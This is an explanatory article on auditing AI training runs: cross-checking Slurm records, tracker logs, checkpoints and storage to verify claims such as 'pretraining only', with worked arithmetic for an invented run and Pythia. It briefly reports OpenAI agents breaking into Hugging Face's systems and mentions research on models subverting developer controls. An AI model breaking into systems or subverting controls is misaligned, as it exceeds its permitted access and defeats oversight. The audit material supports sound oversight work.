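# Cross-checking the logs, scheduler records and checkpoints of an AI training run

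## The records one training run leaves and who writes them

Cross-checking training records means comparing the separate records that one AI training run leaves behind to see whether they describe the same run. The developer that trained the model hands over the records, and an auditor checks them. A large run leaves a configuration that lists its settings, a log of its progress, the computer cluster's own record of which machines worked on it and when, and a series of saved copies of the model. It also leaves traces in storage systems and invoices. The auditor uses the comparison to test claims about a model's history, such as the developer's statement that it only pretrained the model on text and never trained it as an agent (a system that carries out tasks by taking many actions in a row).

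The idea comes largely from Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposed that developers keep a "training transcript" of every large model, containing the settings, the training data and intermediate copies of the weights. An inspector could then check whether retraining from the transcript would reproduce weights that the chips had logged independently.

### What happens in a training step

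A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, to turn a stretch of text into probabilities for the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training begins with random weights and corrects them many thousands of times. Each correction is one training step. In each step, the training program draws a batch of text, and the chips compute the model's predictions for every token in the batch and compare them with the actual tokens. The average error is called the loss, and it falls as the model improves. The program then works backwards through the same calculation to find how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. These values form the gradient. Finally, an update rule called the optimizer uses the gradient to adjust every weight slightly to reduce the loss.

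On a large cluster, each chip or small group of chips handles its share of the batch, and the chips pool their gradients before the update, so the cluster takes one step together. The global batch size is the amount of data in one step across all chips, measured in tokens or in sequences (fixed-length stretches of text). The learning rate sets how far the weights move. Developers plan it in advance for every step in a learning-rate schedule, which usually rises from near zero, holds steady or falls slowly, and then decays at the end.

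Adam, a widely used optimizer, also carries two running averages for every weight from one step to the next, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, together with a step counter. These make up the optimizer state. Because chips fail during long runs, the program saves a checkpoint at intervals. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at that step, often with the optimizer state. Without the optimizer state, a restarted run would not continue quite as before.

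Several units describe the speed and cost of all this. Throughput is the number of tokens processed per second, for the whole run or per chip. A GPU-hour is one accelerator chip allocated for one hour, whether or not the chip did anything useful in it. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, a short count gives the total. In the forward calculation each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward calculation costs about twice as much, because the program needs gradients for the intermediate values as well as for the weights, which makes 4 more. Hence:

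training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The rule leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the earlier ones and needs more computation as the sequence gets longer. For a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, a common shape at 7 billion parameters, attention over sequences of 4,096 tokens adds roughly 8 to 15 percent to the rule's estimate, depending on whether one counts the half of the calculation that the model masks out. The rule also leaves out calculations that the chips repeat to save memory.

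Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the arithmetic the model needs per second, as a share of the chips' peak rate:

MFU = 6 × parameters × tokens per second per chip ÷ peak FLOP per second per chip

Shavit puts the 16-bit peak of an Nvidia H100, a common training chip, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If the chip processed 10,000 tokens a second while training a model with 7 billion parameters, the training would require 4.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. MFU would then be 42 percent, which is ordinary for a large run.

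### The example run and its declaration

Take an invented run. Its developer declares a dense model of 7 billion parameters, trained for 250,000 steps on batches of 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens. The hardware was 64 nodes (servers) with eight H100 chips each, 512 chips in all, and the program saved a checkpoint at step 0 and every 1,000 steps afterwards, so 251 in total. The developer adds that this was pretraining only, meaning that the model learned to predict the next token of existing text and that no reinforcement learning took place before, during or after the run. The totals follow from the declared settings:

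- 1,024 × 4,096 = 4,194,304 tokens a step
- 4,194,304 × 250,000 = 1,048,576,000,000 tokens, or about 1.05 trillion
- 6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 1.05 × 10¹² ≈ 4.4 × 10²² FLOP

Shavit lists 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3, about seven times as much as the example run. At a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip, the example run's 4.4 × 10²² FLOP would take at least about 12,200 GPU-hours, or one day on all 512 chips. Real runs need more GPU-hours because they stay well below the peak rate.

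### Record by record

People write the configuration before the run starts. It lists the model's shape, the batch size, the sequence length, the learning-rate schedule, the mixture of training data, the checkpoint interval and usually the random seed, the number that fixes the order of the data and the initial weights. Anyone with write access to the code repository or the run's folder can edit it. Version control, software that keeps a dated history of changes, makes it harder to edit the file unnoticed, although an administrator can rewrite that history too. The configuration records what was planned, and an engineer can override a value in the launch command. The auditor should therefore ask for the resolved configuration, the full list of values the program loaded, which many training programs save at the start.

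The experiment tracker is software, such as Weights & Biases or TensorBoard, that stores the metrics a training program reports. At regular intervals the program sends it the loss, learning rate, gradient size and throughput, and each log entry carries a time stamp. Some trackers also sample the chips' temperature, power draw and activity through a separate background process. The people who write the training code choose which numbers to report, and a short script could send a well-formed log without training anything. Trackers commonly store the configuration alongside the metrics, and the program normally computes the logged learning rate from the configured schedule, so a match between the two is only weak evidence about what the chips did. The owner of a tracker account can usually delete a run and upload another, but if an outside company hosts the tracker, its servers may keep creation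 times that the developer cannot change.

A cluster's scheduler queues jobs and assigns nodes to them. Slurm, an open-source scheduler common on research clusters, can keep an accounting database with each job's number, user, submission time, start, end, list of nodes and final state. Multiplying the number of GPUs by the job's length in hours gives the GPU-hours. The record is valuable to an auditor because none of these times come from the training program; only labels such as the job's name come from the user. But the record doesn't describe the calculation itself, so a job that held sixty-four nodes for three days looks the same whether it was pretraining, reinforcement learning or a hung process. Cluster administrators can also alter the database, and at a company with its own data centre they are colleagues of the people whose claim is under audit.

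The training program writes the checkpoints. A full checkpoint holds the weights, the optimizer state, the step number, the position in the training data and often a copy of the configuration. Anyone who can write to the storage can change the step number or the copied settings with a few lines of code. The weights, however, are a product of the computation, and no other record contains them. According to Shavit, they are the nearly deterministic result of the settings and the sequence of data, so it is plausible, though not proven, that a developer would find it very hard to construct a second, false transcript that leads to the same weights.

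Storage systems record the names, sizes and dates of files, and sometimes who read them. An auditor who cannot open the files can still use these records for a rough check. In the example run, the weights take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A common arrangement adds 12 bytes per parameter for the optimizer's two averages and a more precise copy of the weights. A full checkpoint is then 98 gigabytes, and all 251 checkpoints total about 24.6 terabytes. A much smaller total would need an explanation, which could be an innocent one such as the routine deletion of old checkpoints.

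When a developer rents nodes and storage from a cloud provider, the provider meters them and keeps billing records that the developer cannot change. The developer could still edit a spreadsheet exported from those records, so it is safer for an auditor to get the figures from the provider. When the developer owns the cluster, its internal billing often repeats figures from the scheduler's accounts. Even a genuine invoice may show only that the developer reserved the nodes, because providers charge for reserved machines that stand idle.

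| Record | What writes it | What it contains | Who can alter it | What it copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Engineers, before launch; the program may save the resolved version | Model shape, batch size, learning-rate schedule, data mixture, seed | Anyone with write access to the repository or run folder | Nothing; other records copy it |
| Tracker log | The training program, through the tracker | Loss, learning rate, throughput, time stamps, sometimes chip activity | Authors of the training code; owners of the tracker account | Settings and planned learning rate from the configuration |
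| Scheduler record | The cluster's scheduler | Jobs, users, nodes, start and end times | Cluster administrators | Job names from the user; times and nodes from no other record |
| Checkpoints | The training program | Weights, optimizer state, step number, data position | Anyone with write access to the storage | Step number from the program's counter, settings from the configuration; weights from no other record |
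| Storage records | The file system or storage service | File names, sizes, dates, access logs | Storage administrators, or the provider | File names from the training program |
| Billing records | The cloud provider, or the developer's finance system | Charges for node time and storage | The provider, or the developer's own staff | Often the scheduler's accounts, if the developer owns the cluster |

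The last two columns matter most to an auditor. Matching a record against its own copy doesn't test whether the record is accurate, and five files from one writer provide little more evidence than one.

### A correct description and a complete one

If all these records agree, the auditor has evidence that the declared run took place as described, but no evidence that the developer did nothing else. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (July 2025) separate these two matters in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND on how states could check each other's compliance with rules on AI. One task is to verify declared uses of computing power, which means confirming that the developer generated its trained models and their outputs as claimed, and that the declared models, data and code have the required properties. The other is to verify that there are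 no undeclared uses, which means accounting for the use of every known AI data centre and ruling out hidden ones.

The claim "pretraining only, no reinforcement learning" needs both an accurate description of the run and a complete declaration. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the updates make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it to train agents. Shavit lists the fraction of steps trained this way among the things a verifier could establish by monitoring a run. In the example run, the description would be false if the last 5,000 of the 250,000 steps were reinforcement learning labelled as pretraining. Accounting for every GPU-hour would not expose this, because the hours would all belong to a declared job. The declaration would be incomplete if the developer trained for 250,000 steps as stated, then loaded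 the final checkpoint into an undeclared job a month later and trained the model on agent tasks. The claim would then be false even though every record of the declared run was true.

The later job could also run on a different cluster. Shavit notes that a developer can copy finished weights without leaving a trace, so even complete records from one cluster cover only what happened there. Scale is a further difficulty. Baker and colleagues limit their study to the use of thousands of chips for several months, while the example run used 512 chips for days, and a reinforcement learning job on top of it could be far smaller still. Their distinction still applies to a run of this size, but their optimism that states could eventually detect violations is harder to extend to it.

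### Who receives such records

Outside auditors have seldom had enough access to attempt either check. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels, which state how far others may rely on an audit, and list the typical evidence for each. At the first level, which they regard as the peak of current practice, the auditor tests the model from outside for some weeks and accepts attestations about the training process largely on trust. The second level is the first to include records of the run itself, namely compute allocation records and samples of training and testing logs. A second-level audit lasts months and might cost $1 million or more. It can catch negligence and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined, but not undisclosed training runs or sophisticated fraud. The auditor has to assume that the samples are representative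 and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. For the example run, such an audit would support a finding about the declared 250,000 steps but very little about what came after them.

The third level adds compute accounting and detailed logs whose origin the auditor can check cryptographically. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe compute accounting as a registry of what a data centre's chips did. A verifier checks the entries, and the data centre then has to show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. They call this last step non-trivial for most ways of classifying chip activity. It is harder still when a violation would need few chip-hours. The model conclusion that Brundage and colleagues give for the third level rules out only undisclosed runs above an agreed threshold, so a small reinforcement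 learning job could fall below it. They expect auditors to find relatively small hidden runs only at the fourth level, which has tamper-evident logging across the infrastructure and inspections at short notice. They considered the second level achievable by early to mid-2026 given some investment. They gave early 2027 as a possible date for the third level and late 2027 for the fourth, both with marked uncertainty.

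Actual access in 2026 was narrower and aimed at other questions. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), three researchers carried out the only outside investigation of the break-in, working for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with the research organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

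The announcement, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, promises access based on each evaluation's needs and mentions checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and talks with staff. That list does not include scheduler accounts or billing records, but it may not be exhaustive. METR is to run two assessments, one on alignment (whether models pursue the goals their developers intend) and one on monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire is to analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

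Apollo Research's terms of access come closest to covering the records of a training run. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, studying, among other things, whether training gives models a reason to subvert their developers' controls. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the team will see relevant code, datasets and the results of reinforcement learning runs, including rewards, and can query intermediate checkpoints. Queries show how the model behaved at that stage of training, but they do not reveal the weights or optimizer state. OpenAI may withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons, or because sharing it is technically infeasible, but not merely because it is unfavourable to the company.

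Transluce agreed to six weeks of access, from early December, to a handful of models and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. These transcripts contain text that models wrote, so they differ from Shavit's training transcripts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the access as not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides on any request for more, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

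Critics focused on these limits. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none of them could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less expansive than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the programme fell short of Altman's promise.

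It is an open question how much a run's records would add to such an audit. Goyal and colleagues measured how an auditor's success at tasks such as detecting lies and manipulated responses changes with its level of model access, number of queries and computing power. They name logs and documentation as resources their method could cover later.

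## Lining up the records and counting steps, tokens and checkpoints

An auditor must match the records of a run event by event before comparing them. The tracker counts training steps, the scheduler counts jobs and the storage system counts files, and their clocks may differ by hours. Collecting and aligning the records takes most of the effort. The arithmetic is simple, and it makes a good first test because several of its results must agree exactly.

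### Requesting raw exports

The auditor should ask for complete tables of the stored values, because dashboards smooth the curves and leave out points. Downloads can leave out points too. In Weights & Biases, the usual command for fetching a run's history returns a sample of 500 rows by default, while another command returns every row. If the full log has 250,400 rows, the sample includes about one row in 500, so it might include only one row, or none, from a stretch of 400 repeated steps.

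Slurm's accounting data need more care. The usual tool for reading them is a command documented in SchedMD's *sacct*, a manual page from the company that maintains Slurm. By default the command covers only the jobs of the user who runs it, on the current cluster, since midnight. Crashes create a further trap. When Slurm puts a crashed job back in the queue, the job keeps its number, and sacct shows only the latest of the records that share a number. The requeue also resets the submission time. If a run crashed halfway and Slurm requeued it, a default export would leave out half of the computation, and an honest run would seem to have had too little hardware. A cluster administrator can avoid these problems with a command such as this one, adding the start and end dates of the period:

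```
SLURM_TIME_FORMAT="%Y-%m-%dT%H:%M:%S%z" sacct --allusers --allclusters \
  --duplicates --allocations --parsable2 --starttime=... --endtime=... \
  --format=Cluster,JobIDRaw,SLUID,Restarts,User,JobName,Submit,Start,End,ElapsedRaw,Suspended,State,AllocTRES,NodeList,FailedNode,SubmitLine,WorkDir
```

The first setting adds the time zone to every date, and "duplicates" includes the earlier records of requeued jobs. "Allocations" limits the output to one row per record of a job. Without it, sacct also prints a row for each program launched within the job, and an auditor who summed all the rows would count the same chips several times.

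| Record | Fields to request | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Slurm accounts | JobIDRaw, SLUID, Restarts | Tell apart the separate attempts of one job |
| Slurm accounts | Submit, Start, End, ElapsedRaw, Suspended | Place each attempt on the timeline |
| Slurm accounts | AllocTRES, NodeList, State, FailedNode | Show the allocated chips and nodes, and how the attempt ended |
| Slurm accounts | JobName, SubmitLine, WorkDir | Link the job to a program and a folder |
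| Tracker log | Step, time stamp, runtime, and the program's own step and token counts | Count steps and place them in time |
| Checkpoint | Iteration, consumed samples, optimizer step counter, skipped updates | Count updates and data |
| Checkpoint | Schedule position, data position, random-number state | Show where the program would resume |
| Storage listing | File name, size, modification time | Count and date the checkpoints |

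The SLUID identifier changes whenever Slurm requeues, restarts or resizes a job, so it distinguishes two attempts with the same job number. AllocTRES lists the resources Slurm allocated, including GPUs if the administrators configured Slurm to track them. SchedMD warns that a resource configured as non-consumable appears there as zero, so a zero doesn't always mean the job had no GPUs.

Weights & Biases adds three fields to each row: `_step`, `_timestamp` (in seconds since the start of 1970, UTC) and `_runtime` (in seconds since the tracker run began). Unless the program supplies its own number, `_step` rises by one with each logging call, not with each training step. If a program logs every tenth training step, `_step` may be a tenth of the true step count. The auditor should use the step number that the training program reports.

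Checkpoint formats differ in their names for these values and sometimes in their units. Megatron-LM, an open-source training program from the chip maker NVIDIA, saves the iteration number and the number of sequences consumed, and also measures the position in the learning-rate schedule in sequences. A checkpoint that holds only the weights would give an auditor almost nothing to count. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) provides a useful standard for completeness. It describes a system for checking fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) done by an outside provider, in which checkpoints contain the trained weights, the optimizer state, the schedule state, the random-number state and the position in the data.

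### Fixing copies on receipt

When the files arrive, the auditor computes a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the file changes. The auditor lists the hashes with the file sizes and the time of receipt, and both sides sign the list. All later work uses copies. Checkpoints may be too large to copy, but the auditor can hash them on the developer's storage. Reading the example run's 24.6 terabytes at one gigabyte a second would take almost seven hours.

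The developer should not learn which steps or jobs the auditor will compare until the records are final. In Xia and colleagues' protocol, the provider hashes a record of each training step, including the loss and learning rate, during the run and links the hashes in a chain so that nobody can later change their order. The provider seals the chain after the last step, and a random draw then selects the steps to check.

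An auditor who arrives after an ordinary run has no such chain, and hashing the files on receipt can reveal only changes made after the handover. A sealed chain would show that the records date from the run itself, but the provider could still have sealed false values, so Xia and colleagues also recompute selected steps.

### Matching names and clocks

Next the auditor matches scheduler jobs to tracker runs. People choose tracker run names, often carelessly, but Slurm assigns the job numbers, so the best links come from programs that copy the job number into other records. NVIDIA's *NMC Autonomous Job Recovery User Guide*, which covers software that restarts crashed training jobs, calls for including the Slurm job number in the log file name.

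CoreWeave's *Run veRL on SUNK*, a cloud provider's tutorial for a small reinforcement learning job, links more records together. Its script names the run's folder after the job number, saves the checkpoints there and lists the assigned nodes in the job's log. Weights & Biases prints the address of the tracker run in the same log. In the sample output, job 6237 runs on a node labelled h200-204-169 and saves its checkpoint in the folder `run_6237/global_step_7`. An auditor could look up the job number in Slurm, check the node against NodeList and open the tracker run from the printed address.

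These links are easy to fake, since anyone running the script can override the folder name with one setting. The auditor should look for at least two links that agree, such as the job number and the node, and check that the times fit.

Tracker runs and scheduler jobs rarely match one to one. A tracker run can span several jobs if crashes interrupt it, and a job can contain several programs. CoreWeave's job appears in Slurm with separate rows for creating the software container, preparing the data, starting the coordination software, training and cleaning up. The script sends data to Weights & Biases only if the user supplies an access key, so a training job may have no tracker run. Any unmatched jobs are covered in the later accounting for the whole cluster.

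The auditor then converts every time to UTC. Time stamps from Weights & Biases need no conversion, but Slurm by default prints dates without a time zone, and the sample log line in NVIDIA's guide has none either. On a cluster set to California time in summer, a crash at 02:10 UTC would appear as 19:10 the previous evening. A wrong zone shifts every event in a record by the same number of hours, so it is easy to recognise. A change to or from daylight saving time is harder to spot because it affects only part of the run. If a job spans the change and the dates have no zone, subtracting Start from End gives a result that is an hour off. If the job was never suspended, the auditor can compare that result with ElapsedRaw, Slurm's count of elapsed seconds.

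File dates are also unreliable because copying or uploading a file often replaces the original date. The auditor therefore needs a listing from the storage system where the run wrote its checkpoints.

Job starts and ends, log rows, checkpoint saves and restarts can now go into one table sorted by time. Each log row should fall within a job, and a checkpoint should appear only after the program has reached its step. Some delay is normal. CoreWeave's job can run for about 15 minutes before the tracker starts. In its sample log, one process finishes saving its share of the weights at 21:36:55 and another finishes saving its share of the optimizer state at 21:37:14, so even a small checkpoint has no single save time. Some programs also write checkpoints in the background while training continues, so the files for step 1,000 may appear after the log row for step 1,010. But a checkpoint written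 hours after the last matched job ended suggests that a job is missing from the records or a file was replaced.

### The counting identities

Five equations connect the aligned records:

- tokens = steps × global batch size in tokens
- checkpoints = steps ÷ save interval, rounded down, plus one if the program saves step 0
- logged step = optimizer counter + skipped updates
- data position = steps × sequences per step
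- file size = parameters × bytes per parameter

The token equation is exact as long as the batch size stays constant. Some developers increase the batch size during training, so the auditor has to count the tokens for each batch size separately and add them up. If the example run had used 512 sequences a step for its first 10,000 steps, it would have processed about 21 billion fewer tokens, or 2 percent of the total. A declared total may also be rounded, or may leave out padding, the filler tokens that bring short sequences up to full length.

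Log lines often contain enough to work out the batch size. NVIDIA's sample line shows 720 consumed samples at iteration 30, or 24 sequences a step. It also shows 81,380,208 planned iterations, which at 24 sequences each comes to 1,953,124,992 sequences. That is eight short of 1,953,125,000, so the developer probably set the plan as a round number of sequences and the program rounded down to whole steps. An auditor should allow for a difference of less than one batch at the end of a run. The planned total is not evidence of how much training was done. At about three seconds an iteration, the pace in the same line, the plan would take more than seven years.

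The equation gives the number of checkpoints that the program should have written. Fewer may remain after routine deletions, and developers sometimes save extra ones by hand. A deletion record or a plausible rule, such as keeping every tenth checkpoint, should account for any missing files. If the developer claims that the run was "pretraining only", a checkpoint from after the declared last step matters more than a missing one, because it suggests that training continued.

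The optimizer counter equals the logged step if every step changed the weights. Some programs skip an update when the gradients contain infinite or undefined values. The logged step and the data position then advance, but the optimizer counter does not. DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, saves the number of skipped updates, and adding it to the optimizer counter should give exactly the logged step. If the program didn't save this number, the auditor has to count the skips in the log. If the counter falls back to zero during the run, it is usually because an engineer restarted from the weights without the optimizer state.

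The data position should equal the number of sequences consumed, but the auditor must check its unit, because some programs store one position for the whole run and others store one for each chip. The position may also return to zero when the program starts a second pass through the dataset. Engineers sometimes skip data on purpose after the loss has jumped. If they did, the log or the launch command should mention the skip, and the gap should equal a whole number of batches.

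File size is the least precise of these checks. Developers round parameter counts, so a "7B" model may have 6.7 billion parameters, which at 14 bytes each would make 94 gigabytes instead of 98. Some tools use units of 1,024³ bytes and would report 98 gigabytes as 91.3. A checkpoint may also consist of many files, one or more for each process, whose sizes the auditor has to add up. The checkpoint at step 0 can be much smaller than the others, because PyTorch, the software library behind most such programs, creates Adam's two averages only at the first update. Without those averages, the example run's first checkpoint would be 42 gigabytes.

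### Counting the example run

Suppose the example run logged every step and crashed once, just after step 137,400. The last checkpoint was from step 137,000, so the restarted job loaded it and repeated 400 steps. The first job logged steps 1 to 137,400, and the second logged 113,000 rows, for steps 137,001 to 250,000. The run used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format whose wide range makes skipped updates unusual, and its log contains none.

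| Count | Arithmetic | Expected value | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged rows | 137,400 + 113,000 | 250,400 | Exact, if the tracker keeps repeated steps |
| Distinct steps | 250,400 − 400 | 250,000 | Exact |
| Tokens that shaped the final model | 250,000 × 4,194,304 | 1,048,576,000,000 | Exact |
| Tokens processed, with repeats | 250,400 × 4,194,304 | 1,050,253,721,600 | Exact |
| Checkpoints written | 138 + 113 | 251 | Exact for saves in the log; fewer files may remain |
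| Final optimizer counter | 250,000 − 0 skipped | 250,000 | Exact |
| Final data position | 250,000 × 1,024 | 256,000,000 sequences | Exact, unless engineers skipped data |
| One full checkpoint | 7 × 10⁹ × 14 bytes | 98 GB | Within a few percent, with a cause for the rest |
| All checkpoints | 251 × 98 GB | 24.6 TB | As above, after deletions |

The row count exceeds the optimizer counter by 400 because loading the checkpoint set the counter back to 137,000 but left the existing rows in the log. It also set the data position back to 140,288,000 sequences. With several crashes, the number of repeated rows is the sum, over all restarts, of the last logged step minus the step of the loaded checkpoint. Each restart should repeat at most one save interval, here 1,000 steps. A longer repeat means the program loaded an older checkpoint, perhaps because the latest one was damaged.

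The scheduler should show two jobs, or one job number with two records if Slurm requeued the job. If a node failed, the first record should end with the state NODE_FAIL and the name of the node. If the auditor receives only the second record, it would cover 113,000 of the 250,400 computed steps, or 45 percent.

The tracker can also hide the crash. If both jobs write to the same Weights & Biases run and supply the training step themselves, the tracker ignores rows with a lower step than it has already stored. The export would then contain 250,000 rows and no repeats. The rows for steps 137,001 to 137,400 would come from the first job, although the final model comes from the second job's version of those steps. An auditor who expects 250,400 rows should check whether the jobs logged this way before asking about the missing 400.

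These counts could also help expose the false declaration from the previous section, in which the last 5,000 steps of the run were reinforcement learning labelled as pretraining. A reinforcement learning program normally draws tasks from a separate dataset, so the position in the pretraining data would stop at 245,000 × 1,024 = 250,880,000 sequences, 5,120,000 short of the expected value. Texts written by a model also vary in length, so the number of tokens per step would probably stop being constant. A careful developer could edit the stored numbers to hide both signs, so matching counts are much weaker evidence than a clear mismatch.

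### Counting a public run

Pythia is a suite of language models from the research group EleutherAI. The paper *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf, Anthony and colleagues, 2023) gives the suite's settings, and the group released checkpoints and a tool for reconstructing the data in each batch. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a version with near-duplicates removed. All models trained on the same version received the data in the same order.

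The configuration sets 143,000 steps, each with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens per step. That makes 299,892,736,000 tokens in all, exactly the total in the paper. The paper also rounds this to 300 billion, a difference of less than 0.04 percent. With a log interval of 10 steps, each model's log should have 14,300 rows, unless a crash caused some steps to be rerun and logged again.

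The checkpoint count shows how an honest run can depart from its published settings. The settings table gives a save interval of 1,000 steps, which predicts 143 checkpoints, or 144 with step 0, but there are 154. According to the model card on Hugging Face's *pythia 70m* page, EleutherAI also saved steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, which adds ten. By the card's account, the main version of the model is the same as step 143,000, so an auditor who counted it separately would get 155.

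The data position depends on which version of the Pile the model used. The full Pile has about 334 billion tokens, so a model trained on it never finished a first pass. The version without duplicates has about 207 billion, so training on it began a second pass at roughly step 98,700. A data position that returned to zero near that step would be correct for models trained on the version without duplicates, but wrong for models trained on the full Pile.

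The Pythia runs probably skipped some updates. They used the older 16-bit format fp16, which can't represent numbers above 65,504. The training program multiplies the loss by a scale factor to keep small gradients from rounding to zero, and it skips the update if a gradient then overflows. According to the configuration, the factor starts at 2¹² and rises after 1,000 steps without an overflow, and each rise can cause another overflow. If each rise led to one or two skipped updates, the final optimizer counter would be about 140 to 290 below 143,000. A gap of that size would be normal for an fp16 run but unusual in the example run.

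An auditor who has the full parameter count can calculate a checkpoint's file size closely. Hugging Face's *pythia-1.4b-v0* page, which holds the first version of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, lists a weights file of 2.93 gigabytes. Biderman and colleagues give 1,208,602,624 parameters for this size without the embeddings, the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. At two bytes each, those parameters would take up only 2.42 gigabytes. The two embedding tables have 50,304 rows and 2,048 columns each, and adding them brings the total to 1,414,647,808 parameters, or 2.83 gigabytes, about 0.1 gigabytes less than the listed size.

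The remainder probably comes from a table in each of the 24 layers that stops the model from using later tokens. If each table has 2,048 × 2,048 one-byte entries, the 24 tables take up 100,663,296 bytes and bring the total to 2.93 gigabytes. The file listing does show one-byte values alongside the 16-bit ones. An auditor could confirm this innocent explanation for the 3.5 percent remainder by opening the file.

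The same early model has checkpoint labels that don't match its training steps. Biderman and colleagues report that EleutherAI first trained the models with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters on batches of 4 million tokens, twice the size used for the others, and later retrained the whole suite with uniform batches. According to EleutherAI's notes in the project's code repository, these three early models ran for 71,500 steps and saved a checkpoint every 500 steps. EleutherAI later renamed the checkpoints to match the rest of the suite, so the one labelled "step1000" contains the weights after 500 steps.

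A checker cannot detect this from most of the counts. Multiplying 71,500 steps by 4,194,304 tokens gives the same total as before, 299,892,736,000, and 71,500 ÷ 500 still gives 143 regular checkpoints. The optimizer counter would differ. Apart from any skipped updates, it would be 500 in the file labelled "step1000" and about 71,500 in the last one. A constant factor of two with matching token totals suggests a change of units, and the developer's notes confirm it here. A forger who invented extra steps would more likely change the token total or the spacing of the checkpoints.

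The names of the models also changed. In January 2023 EleutherAI began including all embeddings in its parameter counts, so the model called 1.3B became 1.4B. On 31 March it replaced the early models with the retrained ones and moved the originals to separate pages. Someone who downloaded a model before that date and checked it against a later configuration would be comparing two different training runs, so the auditor's list of hashes should include the date the auditor received each file.

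An auditor with the full checkpoints could read the optimizer counters directly, but outsiders can't. EleutherAI has these checkpoints in its training program's own format but doesn't offer them for general download, partly because the optimizer states are so large. Someone working from the public weights has to rely on the file labels and EleutherAI's explanation of them.

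## Checking job durations and node allocations against logged throughput

An auditor can use step, token and checkpoint counts to work out how much training a log describes, but not how long that training should have taken. If a job held its nodes for much longer than the declared steps needed, the chips may have done other work in the remaining time. To test for this, the auditor estimates the run's computation separately from the log and the scheduler record, then compares the results.

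### Two estimates of the same computation

- From the log: FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens
- From the scheduler: FLOP = nodes × chips per node × hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × MFU

The scheduler records give the nodes and hours, and the chip's maker publishes the peak rate, so MFU is the only unknown. The auditor can set the two estimates equal, solve for MFU and check whether real runs reach that value. This test relies partly on the peak rate, a physical limit of the chip that the developer can't change.

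A simpler comparison uses time alone:

- GPU-hours of training = steps × seconds per step × chips ÷ 3,600

The auditor multiplies the logged step time by the number of steps and the number of GPUs, then compares the result with the GPU-hours in the scheduler record. This check doesn't require the GPUs' peak rate or the model's size, but it depends on the logged time stamps being genuine. It is best to check the model FLOPs utilization (MFU) as well, because a developer could inflate the logged step times to account for the job's full duration, but that would lower the MFU calculated from them.

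### What MFU is credible

Reported MFU for large runs has ranged from about 38 to 50 percent. Meta's original 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model processed about 380 tokens a second on each of 2,048 A100 chips, which *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) converts to an MFU of 49.5 percent. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 43 percent on 8,192 H100s, and 38 percent on 16,384 H100s with much longer sequences. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives 38.9 or 43.7 percent, depending on the counting method, for DeepSeek's model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market.

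Chips lose time even within a step. In DeepSeek's run, a step took 19.9 seconds, and chips waited for work from other chips for about 2.1 of those seconds. This loss lowers the MFU but doesn't appear as a gap between the log and the scheduler record, because it happens while the step is running.

As a working rule, large 16-bit runs on H100-class chips ordinarily have an MFU of 35 to 50 percent, measured within steps. A value below 25 percent needs an explanation, and one above 60 percent would be remarkable. These figures come from a handful of runs, none on newer chips. An auditor who can time a few hundred steps on the developer's own cluster should trust that measurement over any published range.

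The auditor must also know how the developer calculated MFU. DeepSeek's speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day is 1,542 tokens a second per chip. With the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that gives an MFU of 34.6 percent. For the same run at the same speed, Zhao and colleagues get 38.9 percent by adding the part of the attention calculation that the model uses, and 43.7 percent by also counting the masked half.

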